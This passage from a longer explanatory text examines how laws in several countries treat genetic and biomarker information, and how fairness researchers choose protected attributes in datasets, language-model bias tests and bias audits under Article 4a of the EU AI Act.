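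Canada's *Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* of 2017 makes it a crime to require a genetic test, or the results of one, as a condition of a contract or service. It also added genetic characteristics to the Canadian Human Rights Act. *Uninsurable because of a genetic test* notes that, unlike the British code, the 2017 Act has no exemption for large insurance policies. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Act in 2020 by five votes to four. But its definition of a genetic test does not cover family history, so an insurer could still ask Brandt about her mother.

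In the UK, the Equality Act protects people with cancer as disabled from diagnosis, but it does not count a raised risk of cancer as a disability. A voluntary agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers covers insurers' use of genetic tests. The UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026) describes the present code as the sixth version of that agreement. Insurers may consider a predictive test only for Huntington's disease, and only for life cover above £500,000. They may still use family history, according to *Genomics and insurance in the United Kingdom*.

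Australia included genetic predisposition under an existing attribute, disability. Its Disability Discrimination Act covers a disability that a person may have in the future, including because of their genes. Insurers had an exemption for decisions based on reasonable statistics, so the Act helped Brandt's Australian counterpart more at work than in buying life insurance. Parliament changed the rules for life insurance in April 2026, with effect from 8 October, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) describes. A life insurer now commits an offence if it solicits or uses protected genetic information in underwriting, which means deciding whom to insure and at what price. The Australian Human Rights Commission, in *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance* (2026), welcomed the reform and said it would keep pushing for fair treatment in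 other kinds of insurance.

Wang is right that genetic information is a protected attribute, but as with age, this is true only under particular laws and in particular settings. Under US federal law, for example, it is a protected attribute in hiring but not in life insurance.

### Biomarkers and two state laws of 2026

A *biomarker* is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as a cholesterol level or a protein in the blood. Biomarker tests can now detect biological signs of Alzheimer's disease years before any symptoms. In Penn LDI's *Biomarker Tests and Gaps in Legal Protection* (2026), the bioethicist Emily Largent calls people with positive results and no symptoms the least protected group. The ADA generally presumes that a person has symptoms, and although GINA protects predictive information, it does not apply to these tests.

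California and Illinois both passed laws in 2026 that might have closed this gap. InsuranceNewsNet's *Assemblymember Wilson introduces legislation to protect Californians from genetic and biomarker discrimination* presented California's AB 1798 as covering both kinds of result. The governor signed the bill on 30 September, but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1798* (2026), never mentions biomarkers. It forbids life and disability insurers to ask for genetic information or, in general, to use it. Ordinary blood analysis counts only if it is done to obtain genetic information. From 2027, a Californian life insurer may charge a healthy man more because of an Alzheimer's protein in his blood, though it may not charge Brandt more because of her BRCA1 result.

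AB 1798 also lets insurers ask about family history, so Brandt's premium can still rise because of her mother's cancer. This is particularly unfair to a sister who did not inherit the variant and whose risk is close to average. An exception may help her by letting insurers use a genetic result from an applicant's medical records, with the applicant's written consent, to rule out an adverse finding. Results from home testing kits do not qualify.

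The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0642* added biomarkers to the state's genetic privacy law. Employers may not ask for workers' biomarkers or treat workers differently because of them, and health insurers may not use biomarkers in underwriting. The underwriting ban exempts most long-term care policies. A person who expects to develop Alzheimer's may need such a policy, and insurers have a strong financial reason to refuse to sell them one.

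Illinois defines a biomarker very broadly. Inside Privacy's *Illinois Expands Genetic Privacy Law to Biomarkers* quotes the definition as any objectively measured characteristic that indicates normal or disease processes, or responses to treatment. Read literally, that includes cholesterol and blood sugar. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no court has yet decided whether an employer may ask a bus driver for a routine blood test.

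### DNA and the description of populations

Under GINA, information about a person's sex or age is not genetic information, and under its regulations neither is information about race or ethnicity, unless it comes from a genetic test. Congress had a practical reason to write the exclusion, so it is not clear support for Wang's claim that genetic information is not demographic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* (2015), the debate over the definition dealt with "basic demographic information that implies genetic information, such as sex". A record of someone's sex usually indicates which chromosomes they have. Congress excluded sex because demographic and genetic information overlap in this way, and employers have to be able to record a worker's sex.

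Whether information about ethnicity counts as genetic information depends only on its source. If Ana Keller ticks "Black" on a form, her employer has demographic data, but if she emails a colleague in personnel a DNA report estimating her African ancestry, the employer has genetic information, even though both records describe her descent.

Ancestry companies estimate where a customer's ancestors came from by comparing the customer's DNA with samples from reference groups, often people whose grandparents all came from one region. The company chooses the regions and the people who represent them. When it adds more samples from Nigeria, a customer's "Nigerian" percentage can change while their DNA stays the same. The test therefore relies on demographic categories that people created without it, and it can't show which census box someone should tick.

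Population genetics comes closer to being a counterexample. Its practitioners describe populations by how common each gene variant is, which fits a broad definition of demography as the study of a population's composition. Suppose 5 percent of all copies of a gene in a population are a certain variant. If people choose partners without regard to it, the expected shares are

one copy: 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

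two copies: 0.05² = 0.25%

In a town of 10,000, about 950 people would have one copy of the variant and 25 would have two. These numbers describe the town just as its numbers of women and men do, but a census questionnaire could not collect them because most people do not know their genotypes. A variant is more like the rare disease considered earlier, useful for describing the patients of a genetics clinic but a poor topic for a census.

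Nor do variants divide people neatly into demographic groups. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin estimated that about 85 percent of human genetic variation lies within populations rather than between them. The difference between groups is usually in how common a variant is. About 1 in 40 Ashkenazi Jews has a harmful variant of BRCA1 or of the related gene BRCA2, compared with perhaps 1 in 400 people in the general population. Suppose Ashkenazi Jews make up 2 percent of a country's people, and use the 1 in 400 figure for everyone else. Their share of all carriers is

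(0.02 × 1/40) / (0.02 × 1/40 + 0.98 × 1/400) ≈ 17%

An insurer that refused BRCA carriers would refuse Ashkenazi Jews at a much higher rate than other people, but five out of six people it refused would not be Ashkenazi. A BRCA variant is therefore a partial proxy for a demographic attribute, Ashkenazi ancestry, but is not itself a demographic attribute.

### Carriers as a social group

Brandt's BRCA1 variant isn't socially salient, because her neighbours can't see that she has it and have no customs for treating people who do. The same is true of most gene variants, though two well-known cases seem to be exceptions.

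People with *sickle-cell trait* have one copy of the gene variant that causes sickle-cell disease in people with two copies, and they are usually healthy. About 1 in 13 Black babies in the United States has the trait. In the early 1970s, several states required Black residents to be screened for it. Congress later wrote in GINA's findings that the screening had led to "discrimination and unnecessary fear". Congress also cited a 1998 case in which Black employees of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory said that the laboratory had secretly tested their blood for the trait. A federal appeals court allowed them to sue for race discrimination under Title VII.

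In these examples, the social attribute was mostly race. The states and the laboratory chose whom to test by race, and a healthy Black worker had a grievance whatever the result. A better example of the trait itself becoming social is Orchomenos, a Greek village where nearly a quarter of the people had the trait. George Stamatoyannopoulos reported in 1974 on a screening programme there that was meant to help couples avoid having children with the disease. Instead, carriers became less desirable as spouses, and some families concealed their results. The villagers shared an ethnicity, so race can't explain the stigma. But the trait mattered mainly for marriage, which may be too narrow for Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of a salient group.

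Hereditary deafness is a weak counterexample because having a gene variant for deafness is different from being deaf. Deafness is a social attribute because many deaf people belong to a community with its own sign language, schools and customs. But the most common inherited forms require two copies of a variant, so most carriers hear normally and have no connection with that community. Someone who became deaf through meningitis can be a full member without any such variant.

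The social importance of inherited deafness varies from place to place. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, hereditary deafness was unusually common in the nineteenth century. The anthropologist Nora Groce found that hearing islanders learned to sign, and that deaf people married, worked and held office much as others did. On the mainland, people with the same inherited deafness would often have gone to a separate school and had fewer jobs to choose from.

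Wang's claim that genetic information is not social therefore describes how people treat most variants now. It could become false for a particular variant if schools, employers or families learned who had it and began to treat them as a kind of person.

### Why Congress acted before the harm was common

If carriers of most genetic variants are not a recognised group, few people can have a long history of mistreatment because of their variants. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) did not depend on such a history. *The law of genetic privacy* says that, unlike other civil rights laws, GINA was meant to prevent discrimination that people feared but nobody had documented well. According to *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America*, the House of Representatives passed it by 414 votes to 1 and the Senate unanimously, but only 13 years after the first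 proposal.

In one of the few real cases, the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway tested workers for a genetic marker associated with carpal tunnel syndrome, a wrist condition, after many of them claimed compensation for repetitive strain. It agreed to stop in a settlement with the EEOC.

Fear of discrimination was much more common. The Congressional Research Service cites evidence, presented to a federal advisory committee, that 68 percent of Americans worried about who could see their genetic information and 31 percent said this would keep them from taking a test. This fear could do harm even if no employer ever discriminated, because someone who avoids a BRCA1 test may miss the chance of earlier screening or preventive surgery, and researchers may lose volunteers they need.

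The legal scholar Jessica Roberts, in *Preempting Discrimination* (2010), called GINA the first pre-emptive antidiscrimination statute in American history. She distinguished its aim of preventing discrimination from its aim of helping research by reassuring the public. A law might achieve one without the other. For example, GINA could stop employers from using genetic tests without reassuring patients who have never heard of it.

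Workers have filed only a few hundred GINA complaints a year with the EEOC, compared with tens of thousands under other laws. The low number could mean that the ban works, that employers never had much interest in genes, or that victims do not know why they lost a job. GINA also seems to have done little to reassure people. A supporter of AB 1798 told Californian legislators about a randomised study in which 28 percent of people declined genomic research because they feared insurance discrimination. GINA could not remove much of that fear because it does not cover life insurance.

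### The dispute over special rules for genetics

*Genetic exceptionalism* is the view that genetic information deserves stronger rules than other health information. Critics reply that none of its supposedly special features is unique. For example, an HIV test can also predict illness and reveal something about a partner, and fingerprints also identify people and last for life.

The objection is clearest when two people have similar risks for different reasons. Chaya Moskowitz and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about 30 percent of women who had chest radiotherapy for a childhood cancer develop breast cancer by age 50, roughly the same as for BRCA1 carriers. Under AB 1798, a Californian life insurer may not charge Brandt more for her variant but may charge another woman more for her radiotherapy, even though neither chose her risk.

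Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, accepted that supporters of special laws against genetic discrimination need to explain why they treat genetic risk differently from illness. In *What Makes Genetic Discrimination Exceptional?* (2003), she looked for the explanation mainly in what such discrimination expresses. Eugenics gave the idea of "bad genes" a meaning that high cholesterol lacks. When an employer rejects someone because of her genes, the decision can imply that she is a lesser kind of person, whatever the employer intended.

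GINA's findings partly support Hellman. They describe how Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907 and other states followed with laws against supposed genetic defects. But according to the findings, those laws targeted people with epilepsy, blindness, hearing loss and intellectual disabilities, among others. Most had conditions that others could see. GINA protects healthy carriers and leaves people with a diagnosed condition to other laws, so the history of eugenics is at least as good an argument for disability rights as for GINA. An insurer's pricing program that uses hundreds of variables also may not express anything to the customer, though it can cost her just as much.

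In *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act as an Antidiscrimination Law* (2011), Roberts argued that GINA mainly forbids employers to classify people by their genes and does little to correct the disadvantages of people whose genes put them at risk. Unlike the Americans with Disabilities Act, GINA does not require reasonable accommodation, even for a worker whose genes make her unusually vulnerable to a chemical. Its ban on using genetic information could also discourage an employer from moving her to safer work. A defender of GINA could answer that employers have often used "protection" as an excuse to exclude people, and that a simple ban is easier to enforce.

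A more practical defence of special rules is that people can avoid genetic tests. Illness usually becomes apparent without one, but Brandt would not have known about her variant if she had been too afraid of insurers to get tested. This reason applies equally to an Alzheimer's protein test, so it supports protection for predictive tests in general, which is closer to the Illinois law than to GINA.

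Insurers object that such protection can raise premiums, because people who know they are at high risk may buy more cover. Suppose 1,000 people each buy $100,000 of life insurance for ten years. Over that period, 990 of them have a 1 percent chance of dying and 10 have a 5 percent chance. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it must charge everyone $1,040 to cover the expected claims, which includes a small subsidy of $40 from each low-risk customer. But if the 10 high-risk customers know their results and each buy $1 million of cover, the price per $100,000 rises to about $1,367, and some low-risk customers may decide not to buy.

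The UK's limit of £500,000 for Huntington's disease deals with this problem by protecting ordinary policies but not very large ones. Britain has had some version of its agreement since 2001, which suggests that insurers can manage without most predictive tests. It is weaker evidence that they could manage under a stricter ban, because British insurers can still use family history. In *Restricting Underwriting Could Cost California Taxpayers Billions*, the American life insurers' association ACLI warned that limits on underwriting could push people out of private cover and onto public programmes. It also said it knew of no complaints about how insurers used genetic results under California's earlier rules.

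Part of the disagreement is about what "discrimination" means. *Genetic discrimination and life insurance* found that insurers distinguish rational from irrational treatment and lawyers distinguish legal from illegal, while patients tend to count any worse treatment because of their genes as discrimination. By the insurers' standard, a higher premium for Brandt would be fair if the statistics were accurate, but the same argument failed for sex in the *Test-Achats* case.

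The dispute no longer matters much in American health insurance. Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has forbidden most health insurers to refuse people or charge them more because of their health, so Brandt and the woman who had radiotherapy have the same protection. The law was possible because legislators were willing to spread the cost of illness across all customers. Few have been willing to do the same for life insurance, where a ban on using genetic tests alone costs much less than a ban on using any health information.

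## What the choice of term changes in datasets, bias tests and data collection

Whatever term fairness researchers use, they mostly test for discrimination based on attributes that existing datasets record. They hardly ever test for discrimination based on genetic information, which several laws protect, or religion, which is on almost every list of protected attributes.

### Which attributes researchers test

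Simson, Fabris and Kern measured this gap in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*. They collected papers on fair classification from machine learning and fairness conferences and workshops between 2014 and June 2021. In fair classification, a program predicts, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan. They found that 142 papers used 36 tabular datasets. Many papers used more than one, and counting each use of a dataset as an experiment gave a total of 280.

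Simson and two assistants searched each paper, its appendices and any available code for the attributes that the researchers had treated as protected. They could identify these attributes, or at least make an educated guess, for 233 experiments. They then compared them with the attributes named in the six human rights documents and two sets of rules described earlier.

None of the 36 datasets recorded religion, belief or opinion. Three recorded disability or a health condition, but no experiment used disability, health conditions or genetic features as a protected attribute. Measures of socioeconomic status were more common, though researchers often ignored them. Sex, gender and race received much more attention.

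Some researchers also tested attributes that none of the surveyed laws named, including body-mass index, alcohol consumption, profession and neighbourhood. There can be good reasons to test for these. For example, employers hold stereotypes about fat people. But a paper that calls body-mass index a "protected attribute" will mislead most readers about the law.

The counts cover academic work on tabular data, and companies may test different attributes. The counts also stop in 2021, so Simson and colleagues checked papers with "fair" in the title from two major conferences in 2023. They found isolated experiments on disability, property and sexual orientation, but still none on religion. Adult remained the most popular dataset, with 20 percent of uses, down from 30 percent. Folktables, a new collection, accounted for 16 percent. Its data come from the American Community Survey, which has no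 question on religion, so switching to it did not let researchers run experiments on religion.

Privacy law explains some of the omissions. The GDPR restricts the collection of data on religion and health, and the Americans with Disabilities Act limits what employers may ask about disability. Others come from political choices. For example, a US law requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, but not their religion.

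Privacy cannot explain why researchers ignore wealth when it is already in the data. Simson and colleagues point out that wealth is often what the program has to predict, as in the Adult dataset, where the usual task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They also suggest that people tend to see wealth as a matter of merit, which makes a gap between rich and poor seem less unfair.

Tests for racial discrimination can catch some religious discrimination, but religious discrimination can also mask racial discrimination. Until 2024, US federal standards counted people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white. If a lender rejected Arab Muslims because of their religion, a comparison of Black and white applicants would have counted them as white, lowering the white approval rate and making the lender's treatment of Black applicants look better.

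### Groups that disappear before the test

Even when a dataset records an attribute, researchers may remove some of its groups. The COMPAS dataset, from the dispute over scores for reoffending, has six racial categories. Of the 69 papers that used it, 59 explained their method well enough for Simson and colleagues to reconstruct what happened to those categories:

- 38 papers discarded some groups, most often keeping only African-American and Caucasian defendants.
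- 20 merged groups, for instance into "African-American" and "Other".
- One kept all six.

Only two racial groups remained in 53 of the 59 papers. Only the paper that kept the full data still treated Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. Readers could not tell from the phrase "fair with respect to race" that most racial groups were missing.

Bias is hard to measure in very small groups. The version of COMPAS that Simson and colleagues examined has 7,214 people, only 18 of them Native American. If nine of the 18 had received a high score, the observed rate would be 50 percent, but a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 29 to 71 percent. That range is too wide to support a firm conclusion about bias, but researchers can still report it so that readers see that the group exists and that the evidence is weak.

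Ferrara (2026) develops a more formal version of this idea in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. His method uses a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. It also calculates the smallest disparity that could be detected in a group of a given size. For some groups there is not yet enough data to tell whether the system is fair, which is different from finding that it is.

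Age raises a similar difficulty because researchers have to decide where to divide it. Nine papers used records from a Portuguese bank's telephone sales campaign to predict which customers would open a savings deposit. Some treated age as protected, others job or marital status, and those that used age split it in three different ways. One split put customers aged 25 to 59 in one group and everyone younger or older in the other. These choices, along with the use of two versions of the data, produced seven different setups.

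Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each setup and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. They measured fairness by comparing how often a model correctly identified the customers in each group who opened a deposit. The performance rankings from different setups had an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. The average for the fairness rankings was 0.04. One model was the second fairest under one setup and the second least fair under another.

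Not all of the differences between setups involved age, and rankings based on demographic parity were more stable. Still, a bank looking for the "fairest" model could have chosen almost any of them, depending on which paper's definition of the protected groups it used.

### Tests of language models

Tests of language models can cover attributes that tables of real people leave out, because the people in the tests are usually invented. A researcher can write a sentence about a Muslim applicant without anyone having to disclose their religion. CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes that Nikita Nangia and colleagues published in 2020, has 1,508 pairs of sentences, including 516 about race, 105 about religion and 60 about disability. It also covers physical appearance and socioeconomic status, which US federal employment law does not list as protected.

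Testing whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences does not show whether a bank that uses the model would refuse loans to Muslims. Simson and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had studied anti-Muslim bias in language models but had neglected cases in which Muslims lose jobs, loans or other opportunities.

In *Software Fairness*, Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022) surveyed 164 papers and found that software engineers had barely studied text, images or audio. Most methods also dealt with one attribute at a time, so they could test for bias by race or gender but not for bias against Black women in particular.

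Bias tests that use invented people have their own problems. Wang describes a well-known benchmark built on 16 stereotypes, such as the claim that women should not work in science and engineering. To get more test sentences, its designers applied every stereotype to every group. This produced "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is nearly the opposite of the usual stereotype. Rejecting this sentence does not show that a model is free of prejudice against Asians.

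Many other tests use a name to signal a person's group, which works reasonably well for race and gender. Wang recalls that reviewers asked her and her co-authors to repeat a name-based race test for disability, although disabled people have no typical names. The attribute therefore affects which methods are possible, even when the final calculation is the same.

### The test that divides people at 60

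In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a test of how language models make decisions about people. They describe someone, ask the model for a yes-or-no decision, and repeat the question with a different age, race or gender. The test uses nine ages, from 20 to 100 in steps of ten. Wang criticizes it for comparing people over 60 with younger people.

The ADEA protects workers aged 40 and over, so the comparison can hide a pattern that matters under US employment law. Suppose a model answers hiring questions as follows (age 60 and the two oldest ages are omitted for brevity).

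| Age of applicant | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 60% |
| 40 and 50 | 40% |
| 70 and 80 | 50% |

The model's rate of yes answers averages 50 percent for both the four ages below 60 and the two older ages, so the reported gap is zero. Dividing the same answers at age 40 gives a rate of 60 percent for younger applicants and 45 percent for older ones, a gap of 15 points. An employer who relied on the published comparison would miss a disadvantage for applicants in their forties and fifties, the people most likely to bring an age discrimination claim.

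Moving the age cutoff to 40 would improve the hiring questions, but not those about loans, adoptions and dates. Wang observes that people may reasonably consider age and gender when choosing whom to date, but lenders should not consider them when approving loans. Averaging over all these decisions would mix unlawful differences with ones that hardly anyone objects to.

A defender of the test could answer that it was not meant to measure compliance with American employment law. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, notes that "fairness" is not a specific legal term and that fairness metrics include moral norms. Discrimination can be wrong where no statute forbids it, and a test that covered only unlawful discrimination would leave out much of what people care about.

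This is a good reply to the complaint that the test departs from the ADEA, but it does not explain why the line is at 60. A moral argument for 60 might be that people stereotype the over-60s as frail or forgetful and treat them that way in many areas of life. Age over 60 would then be a social attribute, and the evidence for the line would come from research on how people treat the old. The designers should state that aim, because otherwise an employer could easily take a good result as reassurance that it is complying with the law.

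Giving a reason for the dividing line between age groups also makes it harder to choose that line after seeing the results. Meding describes "fairness hacking", in which someone picks whichever metric makes a system look fair. The table shows that someone could do the same by picking age groups. The test already collects answers for nine ages, so the simplest protection is to report all nine and then make the comparisons that suit each decision.

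### Article 4a of the AI Act

Companies that test a system for bias on real applicants need real demographic data about them. In the EU, discrimination law gives employers a reason to check a hiring program for ethnic bias, but Article 9 of the GDPR restricts their use of the ethnicity data they need to do so.

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act would have let providers of high-risk AI systems process special category data to detect and correct bias. A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The article did not cover providers of other systems or *deployers*, the organisations that use a system in their work.

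*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The new article began to apply on 27 July 2026, a few days before the old one was due to take effect. Article 4a works in six steps.

1. **Check the data.** An organisation needs Article 4a only for special category data. For other personal data, the GDPR's ordinary rules are enough.
2. **Check who is asking.** Paragraph 1 covers providers of high-risk systems. Paragraph 2 covers deployers of those systems, and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.
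3. **Identify the bias.** The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.
4. **Show strict necessity.** The organisation may use the data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct the bias. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job effectively.
5. **Protect the data.** The organisation must limit their reuse, apply state-of-the-art security such as pseudonymisation, and control and document who has access. It may not pass the data to other parties or let them see the data. It must also record why it needed them.
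6. **Delete the data.** It must do so once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The EU institutions disagreed over the word "strictly". The European Commission had proposed "necessary" as the standard for high-risk providers and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Council and Parliament both insisted on strict necessity. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that members adopted their position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

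Article 4a covers only AI, so an employer whose staff read every application themselves cannot use it to test those staff for ethnic bias. A university researcher who studies somebody else's system from outside may be neither a provider nor a deployer, and would then need another exception, such as the GDPR's exception for scientific research. Because organisations are not allowed to share the data, Article 4a will not produce the public datasets on religion or health that researchers lack.

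The special categories of data differ from the protected attributes, so a company cannot tell from the phrase "bias testing on protected attributes" whether it needs Article 4a. For example, trade union membership is special category data but is not protected by the equality directives. A company could still argue that bias against union members harms a fundamental right, since the EU Charter guarantees the freedom to join a union.

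### Two audits of one hiring program

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. If an employer in the EU buys a program that shortlists job applicants and wants to test it by age and by ethnicity, the employer is the deployer and comes under paragraph 2 of Article 4a. The company that sold the program is the provider and comes under paragraph 1.

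**The audit by age.** The program has processed 400 applications. It shortlisted 80 of the 200 applicants under 45 (40 percent) and 50 of the 200 aged 45 or over (25 percent). EU law protects age in employment, so the 15-point gap needs an explanation. But age is not among the special categories of data listed in the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, so the employer can use the dates of birth on its application forms under the GDPR's ordinary rules. It needs a lawful reason, such as a legitimate interest in avoiding discrimination. It should also tell applicants about the audit and use no more data than the audit requires, for example an age band instead of a full date of birth.

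To audit by ethnicity, the employer needs data it does not have, and it cannot avoid Article 9 by guessing ethnicity from surnames. It could ask applicants for explicit consent, but they may fear that a refusal will count against them, so their consent might not be free. It therefore considers Article 4a, but must first check whether other data would be enough for the audit.

An employer that screens applicants with a program could send it fictional CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This would show whether the program responds to names, but not how its other criteria affect real applicants. The employer could also send one anonymous questionnaire about ethnicity to shortlisted applicants and another to rejected ones. If enough people replied, the answers would show any gap in shortlisting rates between ethnic groups without linking anyone's ethnicity to an application. But they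 would not show which criterion caused the gap, so they would help little in correcting it.

If these methods fail, the employer can ask applicants for their ethnicity and link the answers to their applications under pseudonyms. Article 4a does not oblige anyone to answer. Suppose all 400 answer, and 60 describe themselves as being of Turkish origin. The program shortlisted 12 of them, or 20 percent, and 118 of the other 340, or about 35 percent. The linked records show that a penalty for gaps in employment accounts for most of the difference. The employer has the penalty removed and reruns the program on the same applications. It now shortlists 19 of the 60 and 111 of the 340, about 32 and 33 percent. The employer must delete the ethnicity data once it is satisfied that this has corrected the bias.

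| | Age | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Protected in employment by an EU directive | Yes | Yes |
| Special category data | No | Yes |
| Needs Article 4a or another exception | No | Yes |
| Must show that other data would not work | No specific rule | Yes, under Article 4a |
| When to delete the data | When no longer needed | When the bias is corrected or the retention period ends |

Both audits found a gap of about 15 points in the same program, and both attributes are protected. The procedures differed only because of data protection law. If the employer's engineers had called both "sensitive attributes", as many fairness papers would, they might have applied Article 4a to age unnecessarily or, worse, collected ethnicity data under the ordinary rules.

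The provider is usually better placed to change the program, but the ban on sharing prevents the employer from sending it the applicants' ethnicity. The employer can send the four totals, as long as they identify nobody. To repeat the audit next year, the employer will have to collect new data, because the old answers will be gone.

### Objections to Article 4a and the case for it

Two official bodies assessed the Commission's draft before lawmakers agreed on the text: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported the extension in principle but warned of abuse. They wanted a strict necessity requirement for everyone, examples of ordinary systems that might justify using such data,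 and a limit to cases where the bias could do sufficiently serious harm. They also complained that the draft left it unclear whether companies were required to test for bias or only permitted to.

The final law meets most of these objections. It requires strict necessity and states that paragraph 2 creates no obligation to look for bias. Its preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. The demand about serious harm had less effect. Paragraph 2 requires that the bias be likely to cause one of the listed harms, but one of these, "a negative impact on fundamental rights", could describe a small effect.

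Campaign groups wanted Parliament to reject the whole regulation. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, argued that Article 4a would make the use of highly sensitive data in AI development normal instead of exceptional. The groups also warned that pseudonymised records with many details can still identify people, and that misuse is harder for regulators to detect in systems outside the high-risk category because those systems escape most of the AI Act's requirements.

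The hospital records example showed that the point about pseudonyms is correct, but limits on access and prompt deletion are also required, and they reduce the risk in other ways. The GDPR still applies in full, which partly answers the point about oversight. The EDPB and EDPS stress that data protection authorities remain responsible for supervising this use of data, but they would have less documentation to work with when a system is not high-risk.

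In the regulation's preamble, the European Union argues that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. It adds that bias can come from how a deployer uses a system, and can arise in systems that are not high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS accept much of this, acknowledging that no list of high-risk systems can be complete and that undetected bias may put more people at risk than the data used to find it.

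This is a strong case for including deployers. In the hiring example, the provider might have tested its program on applicants from another country and found no gap. Only the employer could discover how the program treated the people who applied. The case is weaker for systems whose decisions matter little, and for those the strict necessity standard will have to be the main limit.

Many companies may not use Article 4a at all, although campaigners fear they will use it too much. Collecting ethnicity data is expensive and legally risky, and the results could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. From 2 December 2027, providers of high-risk recruitment systems will have to examine their data for bias, but paragraph 2 does not require employers to do so if they prefer not to check.

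### What a paper should state

Fairness papers often leave out the information readers need to apply any of these distinctions. Simson and colleagues found that 23 of 262 prediction experiments did not give enough detail to tell which attributes the researchers treated as protected. Half did not fully specify which other features the model used. Code was available for only 39 percent of the 280 experiments.

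Better documentation can also expose mistakes. Of 22 papers that used the German Credit dataset, ten reported taking applicants' sex from a column that combines sex with marital status. One of that column's codes covers both single men and women who are not single, so the column does not show every applicant's sex. Readers could discover the error because those ten papers reported which column they had used.

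A clear paper needs to state which term it uses and in what sense, any relevant law, and the reason for choosing the attribute. It should also explain how the researchers assigned people to groups and whom they left out. This usually takes a few sentences. The table applies these requirements to two of the examples above.

| | Language-model test of age | Hiring audit by ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
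| Term | Social attribute | Protected attribute |
| Sense | People treat the over-60s as a distinct group in many settings | A named law forbids discrimination based on it |
| Law | None; the aim is moral | Racial Equality Directive; GDPR and Article 4a for the data |
| Reason for choosing it | Stereotypes about frailty and memory may affect decisions | The program could exclude qualified minority applicants |
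| Groups | Each age from 20 to 100, reported separately | Applicants' own answers; anyone who did not reply is excluded |

The rule can allow shorthand. Ferrara calls race, gender and age "sensitive attributes" on one page and "protected attributes" on another. His statistical methods work the same way under either name, so mixing the terms does little harm there. It would matter if a company relied on the same wording to decide which data it may collect.

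Requiring a reason for every attribute may also discourage researchers from testing neglected ones. Wang herself sees some value in adding disability to an existing test of race, because an imperfect test may draw attention to a problem that nobody was measuring. A modest reason should therefore be acceptable, such as "We tested sex because the dataset records it." This is less impressive than an argument from discrimination law, but it is often true, and it lets readers see that the absence of religion from the results is not evidence of whether religion matters.
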